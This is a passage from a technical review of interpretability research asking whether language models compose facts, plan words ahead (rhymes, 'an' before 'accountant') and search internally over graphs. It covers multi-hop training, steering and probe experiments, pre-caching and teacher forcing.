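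A harder version of the task seems to require search. The training data omitted some people's ages and gave only comparisons with other people. To work out which of two such people is older, a reader would have to find two suitable intermediaries, each of whom is linked to more than 900 facts on average. With the facts in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 11% and 37%, while guessing would score 33%. The small transformer scored 99.3%.

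During training, the network had inferred most of the missing ages from the comparisons and stored them. When it got the question, it compared two ages as before, without searching. This is a clear case of amortised optimization. A high score on a problem with a huge search space can therefore come from a network that doesn't search.

### What longer chains cost

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the experiments to three and four hops. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 relations each, and on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" They then tested it on combinations that were not in the training data.

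| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million |

The network didn't improve gradually as the data grew. With one million four-hop questions it scored 6.3%, and with two million it scored 100%.

The network needs so many training examples mainly because there are so many possible combinations of facts. When only one relation was allowed at each of the first two hops, it learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. Starting with two-hop questions and adding longer ones in stages also reduced the four-hop requirement, from two million examples to 100,000, apparently because each stage builds on lookups the network has already learned. Three-hop questions still needed fewer examples than four-hop ones.

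Yao and colleagues also report that the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of hops. In the four-hop network, interventions on the first bridge entity had the most effect at the first layer, interventions on the second had most effect at the next two layers, and later hops depended on higher layers. The paper supports this with a theorem for networks in which the starting entity doesn't affect where attention looks:

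```
L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

L = layers, k = hops, p = bits of precision,
d = width, H = attention heads per layer
```

The theorem is much weaker than the experiments. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so at 16 bits of precision the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops. The theorem also allows a network to make up for missing layers with extra width. The case for depth therefore rests on the behavior of trained networks, which look up one entity after another at progressively higher layers.

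Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, had the same problem with data, and so did versions that OpenAI had pretrained on ordinary text. GPT-6 Astra's success on some four- and five-hop questions suggests that much more training or a different architecture can overcome this problem. Those questions also involve real facts, which the training text may combine in many ways.

### When extra parameters hurt

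In most of these experiments, larger networks performed no worse than smaller ones. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which larger networks performed worse. They trained networks on collections of facts with some facts removed, then asked for the missing ones, offering ten possible answers to each question. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, the network should work out that A is C's grandfather.

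One collection contained 310,116 real facts from Freebase, a public database. As the networks grew, they fitted the training facts better, but their loss on the missing facts first fell and then rose, so the best network was often not the largest.

The best size grew in proportion to the data's *graph search entropy*, a measure of how much uncertainty there is in following the rules from one fact to the next. The term describes the data and is not evidence that the network searches. At the best size, a network could reason over only about 0.008 bits of this information per parameter, about 250 times less than the two bits per parameter that transformers can memorize.

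An earlier version of the paper was titled *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Generalization?* The later version emphasizes that larger networks can match the best result and get worse only if they train for too long. Its standard run of 10,000 steps, with 1,024 facts per step, would go through the Freebase collection 33 times. Developers usually train language models on most of their text far fewer times, so this kind of overfitting may matter much less for those models.

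The rising loss in the larger networks fits the 2019 argument that extra capacity weakens the pressure to learn compact procedures, if those networks used their spare capacity to memorize. Johnston and colleagues saw a weaker sign of the same thing in most of their datasets, where the gap between performance on training questions and on new ones widened as the networks grew.

But Johnston and colleagues also found that small networks can get stuck on the less compact solution. They reduced the number of relations to four and trained on ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. The networks filled their limited capacity with memorized two-hop answers and barely learned the single facts. Composition would have worked much better, but learning it would have required losing some of the memorized answers. This is the reachability problem from the 2019 paper.

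More parameters make a compact procedure less necessary, but they could also make it easier to learn, because a larger network can keep its memorized answers while it learns to compose facts. The networks in *Grokked Transformers* seem to have done this. They memorized first and moved to the more compact method later, with weight decay pushing them towards it.

In all these cases, the compact procedure was composition, and nobody tested for search. But a search inside one pass would also need a separate copy of the same facts for each successive step that uses them, which would remove some of the saving that was supposed to make search attractive. Networks that repeat their layers can avoid the extra copies.

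### Do the failures apply to large models?

A common reply to the experiment with fictional couples is that fine-tuning doesn't teach facts the way the original training does. Scala appears in many documents, alongside its creator, its release date and the companies that use it, while Hay appears in only two facts, and a question combining them appears only in the test. A model may need training on an entity in many contexts before it forms a representation that other lookups can use. If so, the experiment understates how well large models can combine most of the facts they have learned.

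Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this concern, but note that the reversal curse affects facts from both kinds of training. The small transformers also suggest that fine-tuning isn't the whole explanation, since they learned everything from scratch and still failed on facts that were never used in combination during training. A simpler explanation is that models can combine facts that were combined often enough in training, however they learned them. If so, large models would do better mainly because they train on more text, and they would still be weak on rare facts and on anything they learned recently.

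The strongest evidence from 2026 that size is not enough comes from *Physics of Language Models*. The test gives a model seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those births. Guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Missing copies of stored facts can't explain this failure, because everything the model needs is in the prompt.

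Yet Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size, did better than chance at combining facts in its prompt, even with ten distracting pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly when it had tables of the facts. The tests differ in wording and difficulty, so their results can't be compared directly. But Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 times as much text as the models in *Physics of Language Models*, which suggests that more training can make a model of a fixed size better at combining facts.

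The invented-fact experiment is weak evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-4o, the strongest model it tested, dates from 2024, and the mixed test covered only Llama 3 8B. A more informative version would use several sizes from one model family and vary how often each new fact appears as a second hop in training. If larger models needed fewer such examples before they could use a fact in new combinations, size would be helping them learn a general procedure. If all sizes needed about the same number, the improvement on real facts would more likely come from the data.

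## Do larger models plan words ahead?

The early words of a rhyming line have to lead up to its last word, even though writing the line doesn't require a model to chain facts together. If a model picks each word without regard to the ending, it may reach the end of the line with no rhyme that makes sense. It could avoid this by choosing the last word first, which would be a form of lookahead. If it also compared several possible rhymes before choosing one, it would be doing a short search.

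### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated both words, and the "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and find a rhyme only when it reached the end.

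When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines that led up to "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", which begins the comparison with a rabbit. In another test, the team suppressed the features for both rhymes and activated features for "green". This made the model likely to end the line with "green" when they made the change at the newline, but the same change at any other token had no effect.

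The team also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". So the features at the newline affect both the last word and the words before it. But the team found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

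### Do two active words amount to a search?

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several alternatives, but their experiments don't show it evaluating them. The sound of "grab it" may promote every word that rhymes with it, while "carrot" promotes "rabbit" by association. "Rabbit" would then be more active than "habit" even if the network never computed what sort of line either word would produce.

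The strength of each candidate word's activation could perhaps count as its score. In the Sokoban network, the stronger of two conflicting path segments suppresses the other. But the network also erases the end of a path that runs into an obstacle, so what lies along a path affects which path the network keeps. The equivalent in the couplet would be a signal that a word is hard to fit into a sensible line, followed by a drop in that word's activation.

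Researchers could look for such a signal by replacing the carrot with something that makes "rabbit" an odd ending. If "rabbit" became active in the lower layers and then faded in the higher ones, the network might have tried the word and rejected it. If "rabbit" never became active, association alone would explain the choice.

The injected words are weak evidence that the model does not check whether its planned word rhymes. When "green" was injected, the model wrote a line that led up to it, even though "green" does not rhyme with "light". A model that made this check should have dropped "green". However, the injection may have been strong enough to override the check, or may have come after the layers that perform it.

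Language models may commonly keep several options open. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) reports that models retain information about correct continuations that they don't go on to use. The models therefore represent more than one candidate, but they could do so without rating them.

### Planning for "an accountant"

The carrot experiment used one model, whose size Anthropic has not published, so it can't show whether planning depends on size. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it does, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They divide latent planning into *forward planning*, in which an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, and *backward planning*, in which the same representation shapes the words leading up to that word.

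The simplest test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". For 105 of them, the intended word begins with a vowel sound, so the model has to write "an" first. A second test used simple arithmetic. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because only one dog remains.

| | 0.6B and 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
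|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "an" when needed | Never | Sometimes | More often | Over 80% |
| Writes "is" when needed | Rarely or never | Just below chance | Always | Always |
| Planning features active before "an" | Seldom | Mainly when it succeeds | Mainly when it succeeds | Usually, even when it fails |

The small models could do the subtraction, because they gave the right number when the verb was supplied. But when they had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They failed specifically at backward planning, which here meant using the upcoming number to choose the verb before it. This failure went away as the models grew.

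To find the mechanism, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate each feed-forward layer's activity into more interpretable features. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have much of the same mechanism but often fail to activate it. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

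None of this had much effect on the cases that needed "a". "A" is far more common than "an" in English, so a model can write "a" by default and needs information about the coming noun only to write "an".

One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word and so plan nothing. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog". Another possibility is that "accountant" features directly raise the score of "an" because the two words are associated. When the researchers blocked the features in between, the interventions had much less effect, so most of the effect passes through those features.

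These results clearly show that models look ahead and that larger models do it better, but they don't show that models compare several nouns before choosing one. Nobody checked whether "bookkeeper" was also active before the model selected "accountant". The features for the planned noun also appear to represent the word in general, not specifically as a plan.

Performance also depended on training and on the task. Qwen-3 models that had only been pretrained did slightly better with "an" than the versions also trained to follow instructions, but much worse with "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the data, since the "an" task resembles ordinary text and the "is" task involves arithmetic, a focus of the later training. In a Spanish task that required choosing between "el" and "la", even the larger models chose "la" in no more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few planning features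 were active.

A small experiment in Chinese had better results. Chinese nouns take a measure word before them, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

### Rhyming without much preparation

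An article comes just before its noun, but a rhyme may be eight or more words away. To test planning over this longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked each Qwen-3 model for a second line. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel, as in "craze" and "page", about 80% of the time.

The model mostly seemed to begin the second line without planning a rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that detect the end of a line of poetry became active. These directed attention to the end of the first line and carried forward the sound that the second line had to match. In one couplet, the sound of "stayed" led to "laid". Activating these features early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

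To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The 14B model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Since it found a perfect rhyme only 60% of the time without the intervention, this is fairly good evidence of planning.

Backward planning also requires the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. Suppose a model would normally end its line with "night" and researchers steer it towards "rain". If the model plans backwards, the line it writes under steering should suit "rain" better than the original line does. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions and had the steered models fill it in. The new rhyme appeared about equally often for both versions. Without steering, the models completed the lines written under steering with the original rhyme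 nearly 60% of the time.

Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random variation would. But the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The two largest models showed small signs of improvement, but the results were mostly negative.

On a few couplets, the models had active features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". To test these features in other text, the researchers activated them while the models continued fragments of children's stories. Without the intervention, one story continued with a girl seeing a cat and starting to follow it. With the "night" feature activated, she saw "a cat in the night" instead. Activating "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream".

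An output passed this test if it contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit. Larger models passed more often, but even the 14B model passed only about 10% of the time. It seems to have learned something closer to setting up a short phrase than to planning a whole line.

### A test that finds planning in every model

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They didn't need transcoders. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines with that sound. The difference between two averages gave them a direction to add when they wanted to change the rhyme:

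```
steering direction = 1.5 × (average for new rhyme − average for old rhyme)
```

Adding this direction at a single token changed the rhyme in all the models, and often changed the words before it. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To measure backward planning, the team took second lines a model had written, deleted the last word of each and hid the first lines. They then asked the model to complete each line without mentioning that it came from a rhyme. If the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, a word with the right sound should come up more often than by chance. This happened in every model. Larger models scored higher, as did models trained to follow instructions.

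Larger models' higher scores may not mean that they plan rhymes better. The measure includes lines that don't rhyme, so a model can score higher by rhyming more often, without preparing each rhyme any better. Topic may also raise scores. If lines ending in "-ight" are often about darkness, a second line on the same subject may end in "night" or "light" without any planning. Steered lines are better evidence because the first line stays the same, and they scored about as well as unsteered ones. But the steering direction could encode some of the topic as well as the sound.

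Maar and colleagues' positive result and Hanna and Ameisen's mostly negative one conflict less than they seem to. The phrase "bathed in a golden" by itself makes "light" a likely ending, so a model could pass Maar and colleagues' test by setting up only the last few words of a line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the line. This fits the phrase-level planning that Hanna and Ameisen saw in the larger models they tested.

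The tests also differ in how strong planning must be for them to detect it. Maar and colleagues steered models towards answers such as "heart" or "eye" and found that the proportions of "a" and "an" shifted accordingly in all 23 models. A shift in proportions can reveal a weak tendency that rarely changes the most likely word. The Qwen-3 models that never chose "an" unaided might have shown such a tendency too. Whether planning "emerges" at a certain size therefore depends partly on how strong a tendency must be to count as planning.

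### Rhymes that models store but don't use

If models normally learned to plan at the newline as they grew, the largest open models should do it most. Ma and Rui looked for this planning in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at different tokens. To measure what was special about the newline, they compared a probe there with one at the first token of the second line.

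In Gemma-3, the newline's advantage rose from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In the other two families, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models. The effect was specific to rhyming. On ordinary text, a probe predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing common words would, even though the rhyming word was, on average, about the same distance past the newline.

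They then replaced the activations at one token with those from a line with a different rhyme. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" or "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced every layer's activations at that token.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
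| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the rhyme information at the newline. The much larger Llama model also stored it there, but still relied on the earlier word it had to rhyme with. The first column mainly shows that a model can find a rhyme. It is not evidence of planning, because replacing everything the network computed at "fright" with what it computed at "fear" is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt.

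In Gemma-3 27B, the switch occurs around layer 30. Changing the last word's activations redirects the rhyme below that layer, and changing the newline's activations redirects it above. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. The evidence comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference from the other models is too large to be noise, and steering gave the same result. Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the newline in Gemma-3 27B and in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. Since a 9B model can have the mechanism and a 70B model can lack it, architecture or training must matter as well as size.

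*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the experiment on two still smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma was given a poem that stopped just before the word that should rhyme with "about". Injecting "around" at the final token raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. This doesn't show planning ahead, because the rhyme was already the next word the model had to write. A correction in July 2026 reports that the same intervention has no effect at the newline.

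Jacopin also proposes that both models search for a rhyme but only Gemma commits to one. Rhyming words appear in the middle layers of both models but last until the output only in Gemma, which has 26 layers to Llama's 16. This is a hypothesis based on two models that differ in more than depth. "Search" here means that rhyming words appear and may disappear again, which could happen without the model comparing them.

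A model also doesn't have to store a rhyme at the newline, because it can attend to the first line when it produces the rhyming word, as the Qwen-3 circuit does. Waiting does little harm if suitable words are easy to find at the end, but it gives the model less opportunity to shape the rest of the line around the rhyme.

### The dispute over probes

Some researchers have taken a successful probe as evidence of planning. The best-known example in this debate is a 2025 paper by Dong and colleagues on what they call emergent response planning. In one experiment, language models wrote stories, and probes predicted features of each story from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen object that this shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it to reach a goal.

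They give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan because each number follows from the one before. Similarly, if a story's opening mentions a forest, a probe may guess that a fox will appear, even if the model doesn't select the fox until it reaches that word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this with opening sentences from children's stories. They asked each model to add a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict which of the four most common animals it would choose. On Llama 3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probes had F1 scores between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1, similar to the original result. Some of the Qwen-3 models scored below 0.5.

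The researchers then replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had planned the animal at that token, the second animal should have appeared in the first story. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model, and the original animal usually stayed.

This counts strongly against a plan stored only at that token. It doesn't rule out one spread over several tokens, since the intervention left the rest of the opening sentence unchanged. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the model may have several relevant features, and that the intervention worked better on Llama than on the Qwen-3 models. But they point out that the stories give few clues about which animal will appear. A "small, curious" creature could be a fox, a mouse or a kitten, so the model has little need to choose early.

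Ma and Rui make the same distinction, calling information that a probe can read "planning-compatible" and information that changes the output "causally active". Planning-compatible information increases with model size in all three of the families they studied, but at the newline it is causally active in only one of 14 models. A study that used only probes would have reported a general trend towards planning at the newline.

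How far ahead models hold information about future tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compares models trained on strings from a formal grammar with models trained to find paths. In the grammar task, information about future tokens fell steadily with distance. In path-finding, where the first move depends on the destination, the models kept comparatively more information about later tokens. This fits the idea that models look ahead when doing so helps with the task, but this study too measured only whether the information was present, which doesn't show that the models used it.

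### Does training reward preparation?

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token would prepare for later ones. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for a later prediction even though it doesn't help the current one. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and this happens to help later ones too.

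Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later predictions depend on earlier activations. When the model predicts a token badly, gradient descent also adjusts what it computed at earlier tokens. The total adjustment has two parts:

```
Σᵢ ∇ᵢ Lᵢ   +   Σᵢ Σⱼ﹥ᵢ ∇ᵢ Lⱼ

∇ᵢ = the adjustment to what the model computes at token i
Lⱼ = the error in the prediction made at token j
```

Ordinary training improves a model's prediction at the current token and also rewards preparation for later ones. Wu and colleagues trained models without that reward, a method they call *myopic* training. If a myopic model predicts text nearly as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model gains little from pre-caching.

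They first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache. In an artificial task, a two-layer network read a list of random numbers. At most steps, it only had to repeat the latest number, but occasionally it had to apply a sine function to the previous ten numbers and add up the results. This is much easier if the network computes and stores each sine as the number arrives.

The network learned to do this through ordinary training even when it needed the sum at only 1% of steps and so never used about 90% of the stored results. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always answers zero.

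The difference was much smaller on real text. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of that benefit at this size.

The difference grew with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues concluded that the larger models prepare for later tokens in a way that small ones do not. This was early evidence of a size trend, although they started from models that had already been trained normally and used passages of only 64 tokens. They also found signs that pre-caching lets models benefit from filler tokens, which would make sense because a filler token is useful only for a later answer.

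Pre-caching and latent planning overlap only partly. If a model represents "accountant" when it is about to write "an", that is latent planning but not pre-caching, because the representation helps predict "an" and even myopic training would reward it. The stored sines are pre-caching but not latent planning, since they help with later predictions but don't represent a word the model will write. A "rabbit" feature at the newline could be both, if it helps little in predicting the first word of the new line but a lot in predicting "like" and "rabbit".

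Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears late because a model has to learn both which word is likely to come later and how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. Learning to choose "an" before "accountant", for example, doesn't teach a model how to build a line that ends in "night". Models may therefore learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce their loss, and may do so first for patterns that are common in the training text. They would then have separate planning abilities for different tasks rather than one general planner.

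This piecemeal account fits the heuristics view. Each new ability would be another learned rule, and larger models would have room for more rules. It also explains why a model can handle articles, fail in Spanish and barely plan its rhymes. But the evidence comes from models of up to 14 billion parameters, so a general planner that needs more capacity would not have shown up. The account also implies that larger models are more likely to learn demanding methods.

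The form of training may matter as much as size. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next word from the correct previous words, so it never has to finish a sentence that it began badly. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words and can penalize a poor result. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues' higher scores for instruction-tuned models are consistent with this, but neither team isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

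### What the Claude workspace adds

The most relevant evidence from a larger model is indirect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that could detect planned words. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens measures how much an activation tends to make the model write that word, immediately or later. It averages this effect over a thousand texts to separate a general tendency to use the word from effects specific to one sentence.

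In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. While it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the answer. The model was tracking its progress, but this isn't latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because the representations didn't cause the model to write those words.

A training experiment comes closer. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted. When they removed the model's internal representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity", most of the improvement disappeared. So representations of words a model might say can influence its output. This resembles the backward half of planning, except that there is no later word that the model goes on to write.

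The lens ranks words by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say them, not by how good the result would be. "Rabbit" could rank above "habit" purely because of the carrot. The researchers report some competition between concepts for a limited number of places in the workspace. If "rabbit" pushed "habit" out, that would be a kind of selection, but it would still be unclear whether "rabbit" won because of the line it would produce.

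## What models do on tasks that require search

A model can get from "carrot" and "grab it" to "rabbit" by association. Association is less useful in an unfamiliar maze, where the right first turn depends on what lies several turns ahead. Researchers build such problems from *graphs*, which are sets of points, called vertices, connected by one-way links. The model receives a list of links, a start and a goal, and has to name the first step of a path to the goal. The links are random, so it can't have memorized the answer. Many of the networks in these experiments are small enough for researchers to work out which algorithm they learned.

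### Teaching a small transformer to search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through graphs. This task is closely related to reasoning. If each link in a graph stands for a rule such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur", a path is a proof from a known fact to a conclusion.

The team measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a model must explore from the start to find out which branch leads to the goal. If the goal is ten steps away but the only other branch ends after two, the lookahead is two, because two steps are enough to rule out the other branch.

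Whether the network learned to search depended on its training graphs. Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, so they give a network little practice at longer searches. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million graphs, mostly like these, did badly at larger lookaheads, including some that occasionally appeared in its training data. A network with the same architecture became almost perfect when it was trained on graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. When the training graphs had lookaheads only up to 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

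To find the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights and parts of the input, and recorded which changes mattered. They concluded that the network stores, for each vertex, a set of other vertices that can be reached from it. Each layer enlarges these sets by merging them. The method is easiest to see on a small graph:

```
A → B → C → D → E
A → F → G → H → I

start: A     goal: I
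```

The network has to choose between B and F. The table shows what each set contains after successive rounds of merging.

| Vertex | Round 1: up to one step | Round 2: up to two steps | Round 3: up to four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, F | B, C, F, G | B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I |
| B | C | C, D | C, D, E |
| F | G | G, H | G, H, I |
| H | I | I | I |

In the second round, F's set absorbs G's set, which contains H. In the third, it absorbs H's set, which contains I. F's set now includes the goal and B's does not, so the answer is F. A fourth round would extend the range to eight steps and a fifth to sixteen, because the sets being merged also grow each round. A network that moved one step per layer would need sixteen layers to cover sixteen steps.

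The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because it had more layers than its training graphs required. This would also explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on lookaheads just above 12.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer can exploit this kind of doubling. For three or more layers, they construct a network that looks ahead as follows:

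```
steps of lookahead with k layers = 1 + 2^(k − 3)
```

Six layers give nine steps and eight layers give 33, so even small language models should have enough depth for fairly long searches of this type. But the formula describes what a network can compute when its weights are chosen rather than learned through training. The paper's proof about training covers only two-layer networks. From carefully selected examples, these networks learn to search by writing down each vertex they visit.

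### Does merging sets count as search?

Under the 2019 definition, the possibilities in the small graph are B and F, the objective is to reach I, and the score is whether a vertex's set contains I. If the network computes both sets and chooses accordingly, it seems to satisfy the definition by doing a brute-force search in parallel.

The network is still searching even though the goal doesn't guide its exploration. It would build the same sets if the goal were E, and would use them only at the end. A chess program that lists every legal move before scoring any of them is also searching. The network's search is wasteful, though, because it explores the same way whatever the goal is. It is also narrow, because the only objective the network can handle is reaching a named vertex.

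A more serious doubt concerns the evidence, because Saparov and colleagues counted an answer as explained if an unbroken series of merges ran from the vertices on the correct path to the output. This doesn't show that the network also worked out where B leads, or that it would have chosen B if B's set had contained the goal. The merging could even run backwards from I, through H and G to F, without involving B. Researchers could test this by adding the goal to B's set, removing it from F's and checking whether the answer changes.

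Training can also produce lookahead outside artificial graphs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that a chess network represents its future moves and relies on them in some positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves.

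### More parameters did not rescue training

The small transformers learned to search only on small graphs. As Saparov and colleagues increased the maximum number of vertices while keeping the network at eight layers, fewer of their 14 training runs succeeded. They then fixed the maximum at 31 vertices and widened the networks. The wider networks reached mediocre performance sooner, but they tended to get stuck there and were not consistently better than smaller ones at improving further.

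The team trained three-layer networks to continue a written-out *depth-first search*, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end and then backs up to try another. Writing out the search made the task easier to learn, but the networks still struggled as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, though the extra computation per example cancelled out the benefit.

The paper concludes that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small networks, and the paper acknowledges that much larger models might behave differently. The widening experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of adding layers. Still, the results are fairly direct evidence against the idea that a network starts to search once it has enough parameters. All of the networks had training data designed to reward search,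 but the larger ones did not learn the algorithm more reliably.

### How teacher forcing removes the need to plan

Language models normally train by *teacher forcing*, predicting each token from the correct earlier tokens instead of their own outputs. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can stop a model from learning to plan.

Their example is the *path-star* task. The graph has several arms of equal length that start at the same vertex, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The small graph above is a path-star graph with two arms. The model has to write the whole path, which for that graph is A, F, G, H, I.

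During training, the model is given the correct F when it predicts G, so it only has to find the link that starts at F and copy the other end. It can predict H and then I the same way, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The trick doesn't work for F, because two links start at A. To predict F, the model has to trace the path back from I, which takes several lookups in a row. A single wrong lookup makes the result useless, so a model that has learned most of the procedure guesses no better than one that has learned none. If there were ten possible operations at each of five steps, training would have to find the one useful combination among 100,000. The model could have learned parts of the procedure from predicting the later tokens, but it already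 predicts those perfectly by copying.

This is a concrete case of the reachability problem from the 2019 paper, since no series of small improvements leads to the solution.

The experiments fit this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. All of them fit 200,000 training graphs, but on new graphs they chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even if the goal was on another arm.

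Reversing the path largely solved the problem. If the model writes the goal, I, first, each later vertex is the only one with a link to the vertex before it, so the model doesn't need to plan. The researchers also tried replacing the correct path with meaningless placeholder tokens during training, which makes the copying trick impossible. Most models then couldn't learn even the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the whole task, starting with the vertices nearest the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the failure, also describes training with placeholders as inconsistent.

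Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that ordinary text gives a model similar opportunities to copy. In their example, a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The novelist had to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model given both may predict the resolution without learning how the novelist planned them. If they are right, a larger model trained on the same text would not necessarily learn to plan, because it could use the same shortcut.

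### Climbing back from the goal

A network trained with teacher forcing can still learn to look ahead. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to write paths through binary trees, graphs in which each vertex has at most two links leading down and one leading up. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the full path correctly for 99.7% of new ones.

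One likely reason the network succeeded on trees where the path-star models failed is that a path through a tree can involve several choices. Some are just above the goal and require only a step or two of lookahead, so the network can learn those first and then extend the method to choices farther from the goal. A path-star graph has no easier choices to learn first, because its only real choice is the one farthest from the goal.

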